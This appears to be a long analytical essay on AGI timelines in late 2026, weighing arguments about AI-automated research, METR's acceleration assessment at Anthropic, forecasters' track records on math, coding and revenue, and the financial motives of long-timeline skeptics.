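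Cao said that AI could not define new mathematical objects. Two months later OpenAI released its proof with the new code. He might reply that a new code is only another example of an old concept, whereas the first person to think of codes invented a new one. That is a reasonable distinction, but by that standard very few human scientists have ever made a discovery.

### Could a machine have found general relativity?

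Hassabis has proposed a test of whether AI can overturn a theory. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The system could not look up the answer, and physicists could easily recognize a correct one.

Much of what Einstein needed was available by 1911. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. The missing step was to connect them by treating gravity as the curvature of space and time. Taking that step would be a much better test of Wolf's doubt than any proof, because most physicists at the time did not think Newton's theory needed replacing.

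But the date makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein realized in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how much gravity bends starlight, which gave half the correct value. A system trained on those papers would have Einstein's question and his first steps toward an answer. Anyone who then asked it for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would be giving it the problem. Wolf's own example is special relativity, from 1905, where the bold step was to assume that light has the same speed for every observer.

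The biggest practical obstacle is the shortage of old text. In late 2025 a team led from the University of Zurich released language models trained only on text from before certain dates, the earliest being 1913. Each was trained on about 80 billion tokens, less than a three-hundredth of what the largest current models use. The team made them for studying history, and models that small could not be expected to do advanced physics, so their failure would show little about what a larger system could do. If one did succeed, people would suspect that some later text had slipped into its training data, such as a modern introduction to an old book.

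Wolf proposed an easier version, testing a current model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data. Something like this happened in February 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer. They asked Google's AI co-scientist, which is built on the Gemini model. Within two days it produced several hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer, that the DNA picks up tails from different viruses. But the system had also received a 2023 paper by the same team that described the DNA taking tails from viruses. It still had to infer that the tails could come from many kinds of virus, which the team had not realized when it wrote that paper.

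## Would AI that does AI research make the long timelines wrong?

Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton each run or help run a company that is looking for what they think language models lack. They could be right about today's models but wrong to expect a long wait if those models help someone find the missing part sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this case in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. If they do, he expects weaknesses such as the need for too much data to "melt away relatively quickly".

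The argument has four steps:

1. Research can find the missing part. Sutskever himself takes people as proof that better learning is possible.
2. Language models can already do much of the work of research, such as writing code, running experiments and analyzing results. A model doesn't have to learn like a person to help someone build a system that does.
3. A forecast of ten years depends on how much research remains and how fast researchers get through it. If they work faster, the date moves closer.
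4. Better models speed up research further, so the pace may keep rising.

If all this is right, the claim that AGI needs a new idea describes how much work is left, but it is only a weak reason to expect a long wait. A skeptic would also have to show that AI can't help much in finding that idea.

Some of the evidence on discovery supports the skeptic. AI has been much better at solving problems than at posing them, and it was Alpöge who noticed the connection that led to the Riemann proof. But an idea about learning is easier to test than a theory about cells, because researchers can train one network with it and one without it and compare them. This test is still more expensive and less certain than checking a proof, because it can require training large networks, and a method that works in a small network may do little in a bigger one, as happened with continual backpropagation.

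### Ten years of research at triple speed

Suppose the missing idea needs ten years of research at today's pace, and AI makes researchers three times faster. If everything sped up, they would need three years and four months. But suppose half of the ten years consists of waiting for experiments, which take as long as before. The total is then

T = 5 + 5/3 ≈ 6.7 years

so tripling the researchers' speed makes the project only 1.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast researchers would need five years.

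This assumes that nothing can replace the waiting. In practice, a researcher with more time to think might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

speed of progress = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Both quantities are relative to today's. The table shows how long the ten-year project would take if computing power stayed the same.

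| Speed of researchers | Waiting cannot be reduced | Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times today's | 6.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 5.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 100 times | About 5 years | 0.8 years |

The choice of formula makes little difference at three times today's speed, but at a hundred times, the idea arrives in five years under one formula and in less than one year under another. Much of the disagreement about runaway progress is therefore about whether clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, which nobody has tested at such speeds.

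Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years would shrink to between 3.3 and 13.3 years if half the time were spent waiting and AI made the rest go three times faster. He may already have allowed for some help from AI, in which case this calculation counts that help twice.

### How much more research is in 45 times more code?

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

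Code is only part of research. Kwa worked out in July what an earlier figure, eight times as much code, would mean for a researcher's total output. In his simplest model, output grows by

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. With β at one half, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. He settled on about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most.

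The same formula turns 45 times as much code into 6.7 times as much research. But this result falls substantially if code is a poorer substitute for other work than Kwa assumed. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which he treats as the lowest plausible value, research grows only 3.7 times. By contrast, his result for eightfold growth barely changes with a lower elasticity.

Both numbers are too high if the new code is worth less than the old. Kwa points out that AI may write more lines to do the same job, and that people now ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. For example, he describes colleagues at METR who generate a web page to show the order of a project's tasks.

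In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also tried to measure research directly, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is more relevant to the argument, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people still supervised the work. A model could also lead many routine projects without contributing to the few that produce a new idea.

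### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has studied whether all this made Anthropic's models improve faster. Its staff worked at the company from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

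The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

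Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index also consists of well-specified tasks, which do not include finding a new principle of learning.

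Some critics accept the acceleration but doubt that AI caused it. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. The research group Epoch AI also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. If nostalgebraist is right, the doubling came from a method that people invented, and it is weak evidence of how soon AI will find the next one. METR also thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025, but its reasons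 for crediting AI with the current pace are redacted.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) expects that extra experiments explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. He changed his mind after writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. METR ruled out computing power for training as the main cause, but not computing power for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips to test their ideas on.

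### How much faster are the researchers?

AI can double a company's progress only by speeding up its researchers much more than that, because computing power does not automatically increase along with them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that the researchers would need to work about ten times faster. Her reasoning goes like this:

- Training runs also get bigger every year, and AI does not speed that up. To double overall progress, improvements in software must therefore come two to three times faster.
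- If experiments and researchers matter equally, the researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
- Researchers use up the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the pace takes still more help from AI.

Cotra noted that this was close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But those reports came from informal polls that counted emoji reactions to a message, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing.

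Tadepalli tested such claims by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI really made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing its best models. In Greenblatt's formula, a sevenfold speedup multiplies progress by about 2.9 (7^0.55), and cutting computing power to 9% divides it by about the same factor. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to use the newest AI rather than GPT-5.2. By the same formula, this implies that the newest AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster, which Tadepalli calculates would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

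This is a good way to correct inflated round numbers, but its estimate is probably too low. OpenAI's question compared the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with no AI at all. Tadepalli himself expects the true speed-up to be somewhat higher. The ten-year search for a missing idea would still take almost nine years if research were 12% faster, but five at METR's doubled pace.

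### What OpenAI's loss record measures

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model gave to each correct token, and Σ adds up the results. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. By the formula, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

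METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

In November 2025, Sutskever expected present methods to peter out, but pretraining sped up within a few months. The speedup counts against that expectation. It is weaker evidence against his softer claim that something important would still be missing, because a model can get better at predicting code and still be unable to learn a new job from a few examples.

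It also doesn't show that AI caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of human research at once. The published numbers fit this quite well. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, as much as the earlier line falls in three and a half years, so it must have fallen slowly between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. A jump after a long delay can look like a permanent change of pace in a record of only ten months.

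A faster fall in loss also doesn't mean an equal gain in ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out whatever models gain from reinforcement learning. Two indexes of model ability showed no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. In December, METR hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

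### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited that score to more computing power and investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

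That figure is consistent with Anthropic's 90%, because Anthropic counted who wrote the code and DeepMind counted how often a person was involved. An engineer who spends ten minutes directing an agent through a day's work would add to both percentages. But once agents do everything else instantly, the speed of research depends on how quickly people can decide what to do next and check the results. Those ten minutes then limit research in the same way as the waiting in the ten-year example.

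By late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements can be true. If new ideas were getting harder to find, AI's help might have kept progress at its earlier pace when it would otherwise have slowed. Still, the October report included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave an opinion in an interview about his company's products.

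Tadepalli also cites DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If better internal AI gave those companies a decisive advantage in research, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, but its newest public Gemini models have largely caught up. He admits that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models.

### Data from outside the laboratory

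Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from an AI that outperforms people at AI research to one that matches the best experts at almost everything. They argue that AI would need data from fields outside AI research, and that gathering it takes time however fast the research goes. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. He is more confident that METR's report has no bearing on the argument, because METR studied only how fast AI was improving AI.

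Kokotajlo answers that faster research would produce systems that need less data. Whether it would depends on what current systems lack. If Sutskever is right that people have a better way of learning, researchers might discover it inside a data center, and it would then reduce the need for data everywhere else. Sutskever's timeline is therefore the one that automated research is most likely to shorten. Automated research is less of a challenge to Sutton's big world hypothesis, because even a system with a perfect learning method would have to spend time in each workplace to learn how things work there. Copies of the system could share what they learned, though, so they might need months rather than decades.

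Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the argument seriously but still has a long timeline, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He told Patel that there was a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years of a software-only takeoff, in which better AI finds ever more efficient uses for a fixed supply of chips and data. That is a large probability for an event that would make the rest of his forecast irrelevant. Patel noted that his two guests agreed on much more than he had expected.

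### Will the chips run out of improvements?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on making AI more efficient, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that hardware would limit progress. Chips spend much of their time and energy moving data between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. He thinks their performance relative to cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time improvements, such as storing numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed, and going to 4 halves it again, but the number of bits can't be cut much further. He expected scaling to remain worthwhile for another year or two.

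Companies can also buy more chips. Kwa says the supply of computing power is tripling every year, which would multiply it by 243 in five years. Nobody can afford that for long at a constant price per chip, so Dettmers has good reason to expect a slowdown eventually. His argument is weaker against an idea that would make learning more efficient. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a general learner that needs far less power than a data center is evidently possible. The deadline he gave also doesn't pass until late 2027.

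### AGI in an economy that grows 2% a year

Karpathy, who has since joined Anthropic's pretraining team, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI would blend into the roughly 2% annual growth of the past 250 years. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures and couldn't find it, because people adopted each invention gradually. He also sees AI that improves AI as a continuation of programmers' long practice of using software, such as compilers, to write better software.

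Patel objected that AGI would supply labor itself, which earlier inventions did not, and that growth had already jumped once, during the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy thought that expecting another jump assumed AGI would arrive suddenly, which would have no historical precedent. His point about adoption is strong, but AI research is an unusual case because the companies that build the tools are also their first users.

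The claim is also about what happens after AGI, not when it arrives. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people now have a short timeline to AGI but a very long one for its effects on the world. Someone could expect AGI in 2028 and still agree with Karpathy about growth. If growth stayed at 2% a year after AGI, as Karpathy expects, the economy would take 35 years to double and AGI would never pass Nadella's test of 10% growth.

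Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, defends a similar position. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said that AI would affect society as earlier major technologies did, "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", because he thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about hospitals and law firms, which change slowly however capable the models are. But his argument is a weaker reason to expect a long search for the missing idea, because a few companies could find it without changing how anyone else works.

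## How have the long forecasts held up?

Karpathy's ten-year forecast for AGI runs to 2035. Nobody can confirm it before then, and only the early arrival of AGI would prove it wrong. For now, it can be judged only by the nearer-term claims people made to support it.

The absence of AGI so far proves little. Suppose an optimist gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and a skeptic gave it 1%. Someone who trusted them equally could update with Bayes' rule:

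new odds = old odds × P(outcome | skeptic is right) / P(outcome | optimist is right)

If AGI does not arrive, the odds become 0.99/0.80, so trust in the skeptic rises from 50% to only 55%. If the optimist also gave AI a 30% chance of solving a famous math problem by then, and the skeptic gave it 2%, a solution would lower trust in the skeptic from 50% to about 6%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why we learn most about whom to trust from the nearer claims.

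A shorter-term claim counts as evidence about a long forecast only if the forecast depends on it. Sutton conceded in 2025 that a system looking for a proof has a goal, so finding one does little to weaken his case. It would also be unfair to quote only someone's worst statements, since anyone who gives many interviews will have made a few.

### LeCun's predictions

LeCun has made the most claims that can be checked. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast episode recorded in late 2021 and released in 2022, he gave the example of an object on a table. Anyone knows that if you push the table, the object will move too. He believed that "there's no text in the world" that explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

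He was wrong. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly, including models trained only on text. He was also wrong about the text, because mechanics textbooks cover this very situation. The object moves with the table as long as

a ≤ μg

where a is the table's acceleration, μ measures the friction between the two surfaces and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.3, the object starts to slide when the table accelerates faster than about 2.9 meters per second squared.

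Even without the textbooks, a model could probably have worked out the answer from descriptions of cups on trays and luggage on carts. This weakens LeCun's broader argument that text contains too little about the world, because a model can learn things that nobody wrote down explicitly. It does less to weaken his claims about handling real objects.

Another claim in the same interview has held up well. He called filling in missing parts of text and video "our best shot" at building intelligent machines, and language models became useful largely through this kind of pretraining. He has since said he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text (Manyika and LeCun, 2026).

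He made his boldest dated prediction at Davos in January 2025. According to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he gave language models a "shelf life" of three to five years. Within five years, he said, "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore" as the central component of an AI system. Later in the session he dropped that qualification and said they would not be around in five years. A robot that plans with a world model and uses a language model only to talk would be consistent with the first version but contradict the second.

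| Claim | Made | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with a pushed table | Late 2021 | None | Wrong by 2023 |
| Human-level AI will "take a long time" | Late 2021 | None | Open |
| Language models cannot reason or plan | Jan. 2025 | None | Wrong for well-defined problems |
| Nobody knows how to build agentic AI | Jan. 2025 | None | Out of date for software by early 2026 |
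| Open models will dominate closed ones | Jan. 2025 | None | Not so far |
| No human-level AI within two years | Jan. 2025 | Jan. 2027 | Almost certainly right |
| A new kind of AI, perhaps with some common sense | Jan. 2025 | 2028–2030 | Open, with small-scale results |
| Language models no longer central to AI systems | Jan. 2025 | Jan. 2030 | Open, but looks unlikely |

The last prediction looks unlikely, partly because the leaders of LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, did not expect to have anything to sell for about five years, according to FutureSearch. That is after the January 2030 deadline, so someone else would have to build the replacement, and customers would have to switch to it by then.

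His 2026 statements are harder to check, including his April estimate that even finding a good path might take five years. At Davos in January 2026, he called world models "the next AI revolution" and said that training language models would never lead to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

LeCun has so far been right to tell people who expected AGI within two years that it was not imminent. But several of the limits he cited as evidence have turned out to be temporary. His record is therefore a better reason to doubt the next claim about what language models can't do than to expect AGI soon.

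### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

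| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open math problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
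| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Output and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd has a stake in this result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. A finding that almost everyone underestimated progress vindicates him, and he chose which forecasts to score. But he includes his own mistakes, and his forecasts for math and programming, though higher than most, were still too low.

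His rule about company leaders can be tested on a prediction by Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported in September 2026, 18 months later, that Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code. Claude may have reached that level earlier, but Amodei was talking about code in general, and few other companies are likely to be as far along as Anthropic.

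The best-known forecast of very fast progress has also been a little too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of predicted progress would take about 18 months. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

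Some benchmarks also rose more slowly than people expected. In the scenario, AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the actual best score was 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.

That survey complicates Todd's conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 percentage points too low for a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills. So the forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate. The largest surprises came in 2026.

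Epoch AI also found that people with short and long timelines were about equally good at forecasting benchmarks. Many of them evidently agree about next year's scores but disagree about how far a high-scoring system would be from AGI. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence for anyone's AGI forecast.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists and other experts were not significantly more accurate than superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple program that extended the current trend, and worse than one that predicted no change. The no-change program did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, so these results don't prove that trends generally continue. But both groups' forecasts were too low on three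 AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

### Why FrontierMath surprised people

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later, nearly matching his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

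Todd blames part of his error on reading percentages as if they were distances. On a hard test, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A better measure is the odds, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones:

odds = p / (1 − p)

At the beginning of 2025 the record was 24%, which OpenAI's o3 had just set, equivalent to odds of 0.32. By the end of the year the odds had grown by a factor of 2.2, to 0.69. The same growth in 2026 would have taken them to about 1.5, a score of 60%. Starting from the 2% that models scored before o3, the same method gives 96%. The method is clearly unreliable over such a short period, but both results are far above 32%.

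*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI now solves about 90% of Tier 4, a harder section of FrontierMath, and concludes that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. That conclusion is too strong, because someone already knew the answer to every Tier 4 problem, which makes these problems easier than typical research. Epoch AI also keeps a list of 49 problems that nobody had solved. By autumn 2026, ten had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI.

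A rate of 20% on open problems is still remarkable, and one of the ten was among only three that the list classed as potential breakthroughs. In August 2025, Todd thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions and having new insights. There is a gap, but AI crossed it much sooner than he expected.

### Twenty-eight years early

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an unsolved math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. OpenAI published its solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, 21 months after the survey. By October 2026, AI-generated work had addressed four of the seven Millennium problems within about a month, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

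Todd had a short timeline but still gave such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

More than 1,000 researchers answered, so the result shows how badly a whole field can misjudge its own subject, even though each of them could have given a solution in 2026 a small chance and the median would still have been 2054. The result is weaker evidence about the insiders who doubt that AGI is near, because LeCun and Sutton make exceptions for mathematics, and Wolf predicted in March 2025 that AI would soon produce impressive proofs.

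### Fast revenue and a slow economy

Revenue has also grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion. However, Todd may have overshot with his median forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies for the end of 2026.

These sums are still small compared with the world economy, which produces more than $110 trillion a year. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July is less than 0.1% of that, and would have to double about seven times to reach a tenth of world output. So AI revenue can beat every forecast for several years while barely affecting economic growth figures.

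Todd sees no large effect on output or employment so far. AI helped with only about one in 18 work tasks at the end of 2025, though that was more than expected. This fits Karpathy and Narayanan's view that companies adopt new technology slowly. But Todd had also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, so these results are no reason to trust one side more than the other.

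Slow adoption does count against people who expected AI to do whole jobs by 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 "AIs function more like employees." Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the passage containing this line as fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Claude Code. That grade is generous, because in October 2025 even the best agent failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Karpathy said that nobody would hire an agent as an intern. Agents later improved a great deal at software, but the forecast was for 2025.

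### The experts' 2050

Outside the companies, long timelines are still normal. In April and May 2026 a panel of AI experts and superforecasters answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defined AGI as a system on sale that

- does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
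- costs at most five times as much to run as a person doing the same work.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the experts are more skeptical than the headline suggests. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% around 2057.

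Much of the delay may come from the definition. A system that could replace most office workers but not the best trial lawyers would not meet it, and neither would one that cost six times as much as a person. The definition is stricter than Karpathy's intern test but more lenient than his definition of AGI, which includes physical work.

There are two reasons to think the panel would answer differently today. Before the survey closed, AI could already handle tasks nearly as long as the panel had forecast for the end of 2026. The panel also answered several months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Hassabis has shortened his own forecast for AGI in that time, from five to ten years in January, according to Fortune, to within two to three years by October.

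### How far should a long forecast move?

Correcting every long forecast by the size of the error about mathematics would be a mistake. The researchers expected to wait about 30 years for a solution to a famous problem and waited less than two, so they were off by a factor of about 17. Dividing the experts' 24-year wait for AGI by 17 would put AGI in late 2027.

The forecast errors were smaller for measures closer to the whole economy. They were enormous for mathematics and large for programming, where computers can check the answers. They were moderate for revenue and the use of AI at work, and most forecasters were right about output and employment. AGI by the institute's definition requires competence in every office job, including those where nobody can quickly check the result, so the smaller errors are probably a better guide to the accuracy of AGI forecasts.

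Output and employment are also an imperfect guide, because they depend on how quickly companies adopt AI, whereas a forecast of AGI is about what AI can do. A system could meet the institute's definition years before most employers buy it.

Given this record, the long forecasts should be somewhat shorter, especially those based on a claim that language models cannot reason, plan or find anything new. They should also have wider ranges, because people who were this wrong about 2026 have little basis for being precise about 2035 or 2050. Forecasts that depend on whether AI can learn a job over several months should change less. None of the benchmarks in Todd's scorecard measures that ability, so neither the skeptics' nor the optimists' predictions about it have been tested yet.

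## What do the skeptics stand to gain?

Several of the skeptics run companies that will do better if others share their doubts. Researchers cannot yet test whether AI can learn a job over several months, so for now people have to decide how far to trust the forecasters.

A motive does not refute an argument. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors rests on assumptions that anyone can check, and it would have the same faults if he had never owned a share in anything. Unsupported testimony is different. When Krishna put the odds of reaching AGI with known technologies at 0 to 1% and showed no working, his word was the only evidence. How much it is worth depends on how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false:

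strength of testimony = P(says it | it is true) / P(says it | it is false)

A motive weakens testimony but does not turn it into evidence for the other side. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an expert with no stake would express a doubt 80% of the time if it were correct and 20% if it were not. The ratio of these percentages is 4, so the expert's word should raise a listener's confidence in the doubt from 50% to 80%. An executive who needs customers to share the doubt might express it 95% of the time if it were correct and 76% if it were not. That ratio is 1.25, so confidence should rise from 50% to only about 56%.

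### Founders with another route to sell

LeCun, Sutskever, Sutton and Chollet have each started a company to build what they think language models lack. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was in fundraising talks less than a month after announcing that he would leave Meta. In March 2026 his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The deal valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, so the investors got about 23% of it.

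The Express Tribune's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026) says the financing makes the company a test of LeCun's belief about language models. The money is weak evidence that he is right, because an investor can think he is probably wrong and still buy shares. For example, a company with a 5% chance of being worth $100 billion, and otherwise worth nothing, would justify a price of $5 billion.

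Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. By February 2025 it was negotiating a valuation of more than $30 billion, although it had no revenue, according to Fortune (2025). It then raised $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation, still without a product, The Decoder reported.

These sums are small for the industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Alphabet alone planned at least $91 billion of capital spending in 2025. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised would have covered about 12 days of that. If whoever has the most computing power will build AGI first, a company of that size has already lost. To attract investors, its founder, Sutskever, has to persuade them that a new idea matters more than scale, which is what he argues.

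The same is true of the smaller companies. Y Combinator's *Ndea* lists 15 people at Chollet's company, and a company directory entry, also titled *Ndea*, puts its funding at $43 million. Sutton's scientific opinion also served as a sales pitch when he launched Oak Lab. He called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

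But this motive explains only half of what the founders say. It gives them a reason to tell investors that the big companies are on the wrong route, but not that the right route will take 20 years. Ndea describes itself as "entirely focused on developing and operationalizing AGI", so it has little reason to tell people that AGI is far away. Sutskever's upper limit of 20 years and LeCun's warning that even finding a good path could take five are therefore mildly against their interests, which makes both estimates a little more believable. Short timelines attract much more money. Anthropic, for example, was discussing a valuation of almost $1 trillion in May 2026, according to Fortune.

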